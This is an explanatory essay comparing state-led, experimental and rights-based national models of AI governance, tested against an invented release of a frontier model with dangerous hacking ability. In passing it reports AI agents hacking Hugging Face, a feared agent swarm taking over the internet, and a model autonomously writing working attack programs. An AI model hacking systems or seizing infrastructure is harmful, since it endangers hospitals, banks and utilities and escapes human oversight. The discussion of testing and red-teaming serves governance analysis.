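# National models of AI governance: state capacity, regulatory experimentation and constitutional rights

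## Three models and the decisions they have to handle

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and habits through which a society decides who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what conditions. Much of it happens in national governments or the European Union (EU), because they have most of the money and most of the power to make binding rules. Governments approach it differently, and it helps to compare them using models of the kind the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, which are deliberately simplified and match no country exactly.

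In the state-led model, the government uses its own power to plan, fund, coordinate and inspect AI. For example, officials decide that the country needs more data centres, pay for them, divide the work among ministries and firms, and send inspectors to the companies. People who favour this model worry most that a weak or slow government will notice a danger, or a foreign rival's lead, and be unable to act until it is too late.

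The experimental model assumes that nobody yet knows which AI products will do harm or which rules would prevent it. Firms and regulators therefore try products or rules on a limited scale and use the results to set general rules. A common tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes or explains some rules. Another is the waiver, an official promise not to enforce named rules against a named firm for a set time and on set conditions.

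In the rights model, rights that people can enforce in court limit what governments and firms may do with AI. Its supporters fear abuse of power above all, whether by police using face recognition or by a company deciding who gets a loan. The model needs people who can afford to bring a case and independent judges with the power of judicial review, which lets them examine a law or official decision and set it aside.

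Each remedy can worsen a problem that someone else fears. An inspectorate with the power to stop a dangerous product could also stop one that merely embarrasses the government, and a judge who blocks an abuse may also block an urgent safety measure.

### Bradford's three digital empires

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) divides the leading digital powers into three. In an essay drawn from the book, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, Bradford describes the United States as market-driven, with a small role for government and priority given to free speech, a free internet and incentives to innovate. China is state-driven, and its government seeks technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. The EU is rights-driven, and its lawmakers regulate to uphold fundamental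 rights, weighing free speech against others such as dignity and privacy. Bradford also draws a contrast that helps explain transatlantic friction. Americans often argue that governments should hold back because they do not understand technology, while Europeans worry more that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy.

Bradford's types describe jurisdictions, whereas the state-led, experimental and rights models describe methods, and one government can switch methods from one decision to the next. The distinction matters because critics have questioned how well her types fit actual countries. Huq (2025) does so at length in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, and *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, already treats her book as dated.

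Bradford also classifies rights differently, putting free speech at the centre of the American market-driven type. But a US company that challenges an AI law in court under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction and punishment, is using the rights model. This is true even though the right belongs to a corporation and the result may be less regulation.

The widest gap is between "market-driven" and "experimental". A market with few rules is not yet an experiment, because nobody in it has to record what happens or change anything in response. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define experimentalist governance as a cycle. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways to measure progress. Local units get broad discretion over how to pursue the goals. In return, they must report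 regularly and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others that tried different approaches. The participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures based on the review.

Sabel and Zeitlin find arrangements with these properties in the regulation of nuclear power, food processing and pollution, none of them lightly regulated. Experimentation is a way of making rules, and it is compatible with having many of them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for regulatory sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that other generally applicable laws continue to apply inside these sandboxes, and that their main purpose is to help firms navigate a demanding statute. A sandbox whose results nobody compares or acts on would not meet Sabel and Zeitlin's definition, no matter how many rules the regulator had suspended.

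Their cycle relies on participants correcting the problems of one round in the next, so it works only if there is a next round and the damage in the meantime is bearable. AI may not always meet these conditions.

### What a government needs in order to act

All three models need a government that can carry out its decisions, an ability political scientists call state capacity. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2017) defines it as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. A high-capacity government is therefore more likely than a low-capacity one to get the result it wants from the same policy.

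For AI, state capacity has four parts. Money pays for inspectors, subsidies and compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Skilled staff are harder to get quickly because, as Lindvall and Teorell point out, a professional civil service takes years to build. Officials also need information to know where to act. Without it even force is useless, because a state that cannot tell who is complying does not know whom to punish. This is a particular problem with AI because the best evidence about a new model is often held by the company that built it.

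The remaining part is the power to enforce, which consists of fines, orders, prosecutions and the readiness to use them. Lindvall and Teorell class coercion as a policy instrument, and money, staff and information as the resources that make instruments work. This distinction explains why a regulator that has the legal power to impose enormous fines but employs no engineers may achieve very little. They also note that no state carries out every kind of policy equally well. For example, a government that can build data centres quickly may still be unable to examine what runs in them.

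Lindvall and Teorell's account suggests that a strong state need not threaten rights, since a free society can have a very capable state so long as citizens hold a matching power over it. They distinguish the state's power over society from society's control over the state. In an image they quote from *Alice in Wonderland*, the Red Queen's freedom to order a beheading is separate from her ability to hunt Alice down.

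In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that individual rights and the rule of law have historically depended on strong central governments with high fiscal and administrative capacity. That seems right, but many capable states have granted few rights, so capacity alone is not enough. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier warn that artificial general intelligence could push a society towards a "despotic Leviathan", through surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", as the state loses legitimacy to private actors empowered by the technology.

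### What there is to govern, and with what

People who disagree about "regulating AI" are often talking about different activities. One is building frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies do this, and a single mistake can reach users everywhere at once. People have long argued about whether the law should regulate the models themselves or their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a third option, regulating the large developers as companies.

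Another activity is the use of AI in business, such as a bank scoring loan applications or a hospital reading scans. Many firms do this, and most already answer to a regulator. The government's own use of AI, in policing, welfare offices and the armed forces, raises a separate problem because the state is supervising itself. A single country can regulate these activities differently. According to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, the US government constrains its own use of AI more systematically than the market's, requiring federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems and stop using those whose risks they cannot mitigate. So a person can consistently support state inspection of frontier models, regulatory sandboxes for business and strict court oversight of the police.

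A government has eight main levers:

- Subsidy: it pays for compute, research or data centres, or makes them cheaper.
- Procurement: it buys AI on its own conditions, or refuses to buy from a particular company.
- Disclosure duties: it makes companies publish or report safety plans, test results and accidents.
- Testing: its own staff, or outside experts, examine a model before or after release.
- Licensing: it forbids an activity to anyone who lacks its permission.
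- Export control: it stops chips, models or access to them from going to foreigners.
- Liability: the law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation.
- Court orders: a judge tells a company or an agency to stop, to change course or to hand over information.

Some of these work without any AI statute. Just Security recounts how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, declined to let the US government use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June 2026 the administration also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. The government relied entirely on procurement and export control, and Just Security concludes that whether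 law binds such power matters more than how much regulation there is.

### The release case

An invented example illustrates where the three governance models differ. A frontier developer (a company that trains frontier models) reports to its government that its newest model has dangerous hacking ability. In the company's own tests, the model found unknown flaws in widely used software and, for some of them, wrote working attack programs without human help. The company has added safeguards that block obvious requests for attacks. It wants to release the model to the public in 30 days through its own online service, keeping the underlying files to itself so that it could still withdraw the model later.

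Most of the people at risk are outside the company's customer base: patients of hospitals that run old software, account holders at small banks, and households that depend on a local water or power company with perhaps one person in charge of security. But the same ability would let defenders find and repair flaws before criminals find them, so a delay also harms people.

Nobody outside the company has repeated the tests, and attacks that succeed in a laboratory may fail against a well-defended network. It is unclear how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, or how long the safeguards will hold against people who try to bypass them. A competitor may be only months from releasing something similar, in which case waiting would achieve less than it appears to.

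The 30 days run from the report to the public release. In that time, an existing team can do serious testing, and software makers can fix some of the flaws. Nobody can recruit such a team, pass a statute or finish an ordinary lawsuit in 30 days, although a judge can issue an emergency order within days.

The example has a close counterpart in American policy. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations, and on 2 June it widened access to about 200. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted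 partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order also lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that should get better defensive tools. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The final text contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The order's 30 days come before a limited release, whereas the invented developer's come before a public one.

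The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the resulting framework as voluntary in name only. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) relays press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of users, which is some evidence for that view. Whether such a request amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses. A June 2026 Just Security essay argues that the courts would have stopped an openly compulsory scheme at once because no statute authorized it.

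In the release case, several of the eight levers are of little use. Subsidy is far too slow. Liability compensates people only after they are harmed, though the prospect of it may make the company more careful beforehand. A supporter of the state-led model would send government engineers to test the AI model and let officials hold the release if the results were bad. An experimentalist would release it in stages, first to vetted defenders, with a written record of what happened and agreed conditions for widening access or cutting it off. A defender of the rights model would want to know which statute allows the government to delay the release, what reasons it must give, and whether the company or a worried patient can challenge the decision before a judge.

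How well any of these answers would work depends on questions that existing regimes can help to settle:

- Can the state direct? Do public plans and money produce a stronger AI sector than firms would have built anyway?
- Can it see? Do officials know enough about frontier models to judge them in time?
- Do trials teach? Do sandboxes and waivers yield results that regulators turn into better rules?
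- Who may write the rules? In a federal country, how far can the states go on their own?
- Do courts restrain? When a government misuses AI, do judges stop it soon enough to matter?
- Can rights be secured in advance? Can detailed rules protect people before the harm, or do they have to sue afterwards?

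## The case for state-led scale and coordination

Supporters of the state-led model argue that a company cannot solve some problems alone, even when its managers are careful. Their four arguments concern coordination, accidents, competition and liberty. People who accept all four still disagree about how much the government should do.

### Why firms are not enough

A large data centre needs chips, electricity, land, engineers and data, and a different office controls access to each. A utility regulator approves the power line, a trade ministry decides which chips may cross the border, an immigration service admits foreign engineers, and a public health service may hold the best medical data. A company has to bargain with each office separately, whereas a national government can direct them all and decide the order in which they act. *AI and Leviathan*, Samuel Hammond's series for the Foundation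 for American Innovation, explains the general reason using the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm. Companies do work in-house when finding, paying and checking contractors would cost too much. Similarly, governments provide roads and bridges because private bargaining among so many competing interests would be impractical.

American history offers precedents for state-led development. According to an account on the business news site PYMNTS, the United States industrialised through a mix of tariffs, public procurement and public investment known as the American System. The New Deal and wartime mobilisation later spread industry further. Hammond also cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. These cases show that a state can organise such an effort, but they don't show that state leadership is necessary. American companies developed their leading AI models largely with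 private money, so the argument applies better to power lines and visas than to research.

Companies may skip safeguards that would benefit society if they don't have to pay for all the damage an accident causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance that a model causes $100 billion of damage. It is worth $1 billion to society. If victims could recover only $5 billion, because many could not trace the attack or because the company would go bankrupt first, the safeguard is worth only $50 million to the company, less than it costs. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that companies would be unlikely to take enough precautions without tort liability, the legal duty to compensate people they harm, and that existing tort law may not supply enough of it. The paper proposes reforming that law, which does not require state planning.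 Inspection becomes necessary when the harm is too large to compensate, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects harm on that scale. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is an informed guess from someone with a commercial stake.

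A company that slows down alone mostly hands its lead to a rival. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, gives the example of the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to stop training for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. The labs could sign a contract, but US courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. The verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. A statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove this antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

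But governments race too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk looks larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A national law can slow the race among companies under its jurisdiction, but a national programme to beat a foreign rival may speed up the race between the superpowers.

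The argument about liberty comes mainly from Hammond and addresses readers who distrust the state. In medieval Europe, Hammond writes, liberty meant a lord's right to govern an estate, and individual liberty came with consolidated nation states and impersonal courts. Hammond takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and an absent one, in which state and society keep each other in check. Switzerland can be both very decentralised and very free because sound institutions hold it together. In Afghanistan, a weak state gave the Taliban an opening to offer order on their own terms.

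To show how AI could push a country out of the corridor, Hammond imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Everyone would end up with a pair, even if they all preferred a world without them. Society could change its norms, shield its buildings or regulate the glasses. If the government does too little, private organisations fill the gap, as airports already do with scanners and searches. The Fifth Amendment stops the police from forcing suspects to incriminate themselves, but it does not bind most private organisations. Hammond extends this trend into a fictional 2040s, when company towns have checkpoints and nobody can stop engineers in a private city who are preparing to switch on a superintelligent system. The scenario is speculation, as Hammond says, and his reading of history is one of several. Even so, the argument identifies a danger that people who worry only about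 government power tend to miss.

### A state that directs and a state that sees

These arguments can support two quite different roles for government. It can decide what the country should build and move money, electricity and people towards it, or it can leave those choices to companies for now and focus on learning what they are building and preparing to act.

In a state-directed model, a planning centre would begin by estimating how much compute the country needs, by when, and which shortage will hold it back first. It then assigns each shortage to a public body. One ministry reserves grid capacity, another speeds up visas, and a public fund lends to a chip plant on terms that no private bank would offer. The government builds or rents public compute and shares it among universities, start-ups and agencies. Ministries also promise to buy the resulting systems, so that suppliers can borrow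 against known orders. At fixed intervals the centre compares results with targets and withdraws money from projects that miss them. This last step is politically the hardest, because by then the projects have employees and supporters in parliament. Winter and Bullock discuss, without endorsing, an extreme version proposed by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the US government would ban private work on transformative AI and put trillions of dollars into its own project.

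*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, is the fullest account of a state that sees. Winter and Bullock start from four premises. AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. A technology with that much military value will need some government oversight. And the institutions to provide it take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. The programme would run roughly as follows:

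1. Frontier developers send safety results and security details to a federal office and publish whatever is not sensitive. An abandoned Biden-era rule would have required, by Winter and Bullock's reckoning, one email every few months from each of about five companies.
2. Auditors check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
3. The law protects employees who report a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a rule. California's protections cover only staff who work on catastrophic risk.
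4. Government testers examine models, and public money helps independent evaluators to grow.
5. Agencies hire more experts than their present work requires, and help companies to protect their models from foreign spies.
6. If a danger becomes clear, the government regulates, using rules that it can update quickly.

The sixth step depends on careful drafting beforehand. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models count. They also suggest if-then rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

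Many supporters of a capable state would add broad emergency powers. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave these out because a government could turn them against its own citizens and companies. This makes their version less intrusive, but officials may fully understand a danger and still lack the authority to stop it.

Since their essay appeared, political demands have gone beyond government monitoring of AI. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause but wants legislation that includes testing, embedded outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three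 serious bills before it by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, one of the three, would also require approval before release.

### The institutions it needs

Both versions need most of the same institutions, in different proportions:

- A planning centre: it has the authority to overrule ministries. A seeing state needs a small one, to pass sensitive information between agencies that would otherwise meet for the first time in an emergency.
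- Patient finance: a development bank or public fund can wait ten years or more for a return. Only a directing state needs this on a large scale.
- A technical testing body: its engineers run dangerous tests themselves, on secure computers. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a legal foundation, more money and a wider mandate.
- Salaries that attract experts: private pay can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude. A reserve corps of private-sector specialists, whom the government could call on in a crisis, would reduce the cost.
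- Legal power to demand information: this has to come from a statute if it is to last. The Biden-era reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law with contested reach over AI, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.
- Protection against capture: a captured regulator serves the industry it oversees. The Decoder describes a safeguard in Anthropic's own proposal, under which developers must hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop them from shopping for a lenient one.

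In a review of OpenAI's plan for regulating frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what the proposed regime needs to function does not exist yet, and that much of the work of building it falls to policymakers.

### The release case under the state-led model

The 30 days in the release case are enough only if the law, the engineers and the secure computers are in place before the developer's report arrives. The law would require the developer to notify the testing body and give it access to the model, the test results and a list of the flaws the model found. The testing body would alert the cyber defence agency, which would pass each flaw privately to the software's maker. The planning centre would warn the ministries responsible for hospitals, banks and utilities.

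Government engineers would spend about three weeks trying to answer the questions the company's report leaves open. They would repeat the company's tests on copies of old hospital and utility systems, measure how much more a moderately skilled criminal could do with the model, and test its safeguards by attacking them.

The testers would send written findings to a named official, who would make the decision. Separating the two jobs matters because testers can measure how often an attack works, but weighing a hospital's risk against a defender's need is a political judgment. The official would also need a legal threshold for acting. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

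On day 30 the official could allow the release, limit it to vetted defenders or hold it for a fixed period, after which a further delay would require new evidence. If the testers have not finished, the outcome depends on the legal default. Under default approval, an understaffed office would let everything through, while under default refusal it would hold up the whole industry. A short automatic extension with a final deadline is probably the best compromise. A domestic competitor a few months behind would face the same process, so waiting would put the developer at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary delay would, though a foreign competitor might not face it.

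A state with the power to direct AI developers could also pay for hospitals to repair their systems and buy early access to the model for the people defending public systems, which would offset some of the developer's losses. A state with only the power to inspect models would know as much about this one, but it could only ask the company to wait unless the legislature had already passed a rule requiring a delay in such cases.

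The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 gives the US government no formal power to hold back a model's release, yet it leaves companies uncertain about the government's decisions. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the order sets no deadline for answering a developer who asks whether its model is covered, and gives the developer little room to challenge the classified determination.

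### Objections and replies

Hammond accepts the old objection that planners know too little. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine scattered knowledge that no central office could collect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* adds that the US government has regulated even ordinary economic matters badly. From the left, the AI Now Institute warns against unconditional support for the largest AI companies, because promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive.

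Hammond replies that what a state can know changes with technology. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor, and AI may make monitoring easier still. But monitoring officials is a different skill from choosing industries, so his reply supports state monitoring far more strongly than state direction of industry. Winter and Bullock largely agree with the objection. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete, and conclude that governments should learn first and write detailed rules later. China's industrial policy offers the largest body of evidence on whether a state that directs industry can overcome the problem.

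People of very different politics worry about regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design the approval process for competing cheap generics, and suggests that the targets are openly released models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Karpf still favours regulation, as long as the industry does not police itself. Supporters of the state-led model can answer that leaving the rules to companies openly gives them the control they would gain through capture. That is a good answer to people who want no regulator, but it does not show how to keep a regulator independent. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and Britain's AI Security Institute counts recruiting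 from those companies as a measure of its success.

The remaining objection is that emergency powers outlast emergencies. Hammond cites the security measures adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They remain although fear of terrorism has faded, and the government has turned some of them on domestic threats. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a similar bind over AI, in which security hawks find its unchecked spread intolerable and many others find the government's likely response almost as bad.

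Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is the most likely to panic, and that better information leads to milder measures. They also propose that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would address part of a danger that Bullock and colleagues describe, in which software takes over decisions that civil servants now make with some discretion. Winter and Bullock admit that a regulator with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and they rely on Congress and the White House to restrain it. But in their main example of abuse, the government's dispute with Anthropic, the executive branch misused its powers.

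## The case for entrepreneurial experimentation

The experimental model builds on Hayek's objection to central planning, which is also a problem for supporters of the state-led model. If no central office can collect what people need to know about a technology, they have to learn it by using the technology. Supporters of the experimental model disagree about whether courts, companies, licensed private regulators or governments should turn what people learn into rules.

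### Why knowledge has to come from use

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that running an economy would be a mathematical exercise if one mind knew every resource and preference. In reality, each person knows a little about a particular place and moment, such as which machine is idle, and much of that knowledge would be out of date before it reached a ministry.

Much of the relevant knowledge about AI does not exist yet. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, note that the engineers who build a language model cannot anticipate or test every use of it, while the people who invent those uses did not design the model and may not see how it can fail. Nabil (2025), in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, notes that the pace of recent chatbot development would have been hard to predict even five years earlier. Risk also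 varies within a single workplace. In a nuclear plant, software that optimises operations could do serious harm, whereas software that looks for surface blemishes is far less dangerous. A law that put all critical infrastructure in one category would treat both alike.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, draws from this a default rule called permissionless innovation, under which people may build and sell new things without asking first. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer contrasts it with the "mother, may I" approach of the precautionary principle. Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a product. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* reproduces a version of the rule in which innovation continues unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. According to the R Street Institute's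 *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer makes an exception for a concrete, near-term threat and would address specific abuses with targeted laws.

One good reason for such a default is that when a regulator blocks a good product, the patients it would have helped never hear of it, so nobody corrects the mistake. Letting a bad product through, by contrast, leads to complaints and lawsuits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute extends the argument to subsidies, which it counts as a form of regulation because a government that finances AI will try to shape it.

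### Free entry with liability afterwards

In the simplest form of experimentation, a company launches its product without prior approval and ordinary law deals with any harm. Suppose a start-up sells a program that drafts tenancy agreements, and a faulty clause costs a landlord $20,000. The landlord sues. If the court finds that a careful company would have caught the error, rivals learn roughly how much care the law requires, and insurers can charge more to firms that take less. The case then produces a rule about a danger that no legislator had listed. In Winter and Bullock's summary of Thierer's position, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force.

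American courts have many AI lawsuits to learn from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a count in which lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But courts see only the harms that somebody can trace, prove and afford to litigate, and a judgment may arrive after the company has replaced the product.

### Rules made by firms, insurers and auditors

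Companies can also write the rules themselves, an arrangement known as private governance. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, defends it in *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. A company might try two privacy settings on different groups of users, measure the results and keep the better one, while users who dislike its rules move to a competitor. Frazier thinks this is a better way to test rules than passing laws in American state legislatures. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and Google can revise a policy without the public consultation that a government agency must hold, while states often leave failed laws in force.

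Frazier acknowledges that the argument depends on a healthy market, in which new firms keep entering and users can easily switch. What the company measures also matters, because a trial that finds which setting keeps people online longest will not show which one is good for them.

Outside bodies can supply some of the missing discipline. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) favour voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups develop together, calling them the most promising "second-best" when ideal governance is out of reach. Insurers have a more direct stake. The Institute for Law & AI explains that they price risk, monitor their customers and enforce private safety standards. American fire codes began this way. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments now usually adopt the codes that it and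 a similar private body write.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide what counts as fair or safe enough. They propose regulatory markets, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, either companies or non-profits. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and obey its requirements, but can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

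The main example concerns the risk that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, whose staff try to make the model misbehave. A public panel of experts judges these firms against a general standard, such as high confidence that the model does not help terrorists produce listed toxins. The panel first relies on its own judgment about what "high confidence" requires, then adds specific measurements as evidence accumulates. Licensed firms compete on cost and convenience, but are not supposed to be able to compete on leniency, because the same public standard applies to all of them.

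This gives investors a reason to pay for better testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would invent. It might also let a government supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) But the market for frontier models may be too small, since two or three developers could hardly sustain several competing regulators, as Hadfield and Clark concede. The scheme therefore suits hiring software or bank lending better.

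American lawmakers have adopted parts of the idea. Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers. In July 2026 no other US AI law did, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, does not require developers to hire a verifier. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving verifiers, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version would have protected certified developers from such lawsuits, which would have weakened the liability that other forms of experimentation depend on.

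### Governments that compare their own rules

Sabel and Zeitlin's experimentalist governance applies trial and error to the rules themselves. Suppose three regional authorities want to reduce discrimination by hiring software. One requires a yearly audit, another gives rejected applicants a human review, and the third only collects complaints. All three report the same measures, such as rejection rates by group and the cost to employers. After two years they compare results and revise both their common goals and their local rules. If the regions report different measures, they have three different laws but cannot easily compare the results. This is a common weakness of the claim that American states are laboratories.

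Sabel and Zeitlin recommend the method where "strategic uncertainty" prevails, meaning that people can define a workable solution only while pursuing it. Their example from forestry shows that comparison can tighten rules as well as loosen them. Retailers, public purchasing agencies and industry associations compared the Forest Stewardship Council's certificates for sustainable timber with those of its business-led rivals. The rivals raised their standards, and the Council made certification cheaper and more practical, although the two sides still disagreed on important points.

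The US energy research agency ARPA-E manages its grants in a similar way. Its directors track projects closely, revise goals with the researchers and end projects that keep failing. Research summarised by Ditta at Harvard's Kennedy School found that ARPA-E projects produced patents at a higher rate than other research funded by the Department of Energy. This is encouraging evidence for managing research this way, but ending a grant is much easier than repealing a law that firms and voters have got used to.

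### What experimentation needs

A company that can launch without permission needs to know what harms it will be liable for. Clear liability law sets how much responsibility the developer, the business that uses the model and the end user each bear for a harm. CSIS reports that developers' contracts currently cap their liability, which shifts the remaining risk to business customers and then to consumers. Fast courts also matter, because a judge who can order a product off the market within days can stop a small failure from growing.

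Insurers are the weakest part of the system. CSIS cites a report that state officials approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover only $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI could reportedly buy no more than about $300 million. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist, and they have little loss history to use in setting prices. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies that never mention AI may cover still others by default. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, to provide the missing loss data. The cyber insurance market took about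 20 years to mature.

Governments also need staff who can interpret the results. An agency with a few good statisticians and engineers can specify what firms must record, notice when a trial has no comparison group, and tell the legislature which rule to change. Hadfield and Clark accept that outsourcing regulation reduces the need for such staff but does not remove it.

The legislature then has to act on what it learns. A sunset clause forces it to do so by setting a date on which a law expires unless legislators renew it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, illustrates the need with an American rule that truck drivers must place warning triangles behind a stopped lorry. The rule was once sensible, but a driverless lorry has nobody to put the triangles out. Frazier admits that sunsets often disappoint. Legislators promise opponents a serious review, but political priorities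 shift and the temporary law becomes permanent. A vague clause also leaves companies unsure whether the rule will survive. The remedy is to write the criteria for renewal into the law from the start and pay independent researchers to apply them.

Where a sunset clause is politically impossible, Frazier would at least require regular reviews. Such reviews have a mixed record. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations, and little changed. A later study of hundreds of reviews found that agencies had altered the text 90% of the time. Frazier takes this as a sign that legislators often get statutes wrong too, but the 90% includes mere clarifications, so it is weak evidence of how many rules had failed.

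A sunrise clause delays a law's start until the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. California's privacy agency missed its statutory deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed the rules. A sunrise clause would have tied the start date to hiring enough staff. However, it also lets opponents block a law by denying the regulator the budget it needs to get ready. A fixed latest start date would reduce that risk.

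### The release case under the experimental model

The release case divides supporters of experimentation. Under permissionless innovation, the developer could normally go ahead, but working attack programs for widely used software look like the concrete, near-term threats for which Thierer makes an exception. Those who think the threat is proven can support a delay, but others can oppose it because nobody has repeated the company's tests.

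Staged access is an option between full release and refusal. During the 30 days, the developer would open the model to a few dozen vetted defenders, including the makers of the software with the newly found flaws. They would record every flaw, how long the repair took and any attempt at misuse. On day 30, access would widen to identified customers, with usage limits and monitoring, if the results met conditions set on day one. One condition might be that the makers of hospital and utility software had repaired most of the serious flaws. Public release would follow when the next set of conditions was met.

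This plan measures benefits better than dangers. Vetted defenders will show how quickly the model helps them repair software, but they won't behave like criminals. The developer would therefore also need to pay attackers, ideally from a licensed firm of the kind Hadfield and Clark describe, to spend the same weeks trying to defeat the safeguards.

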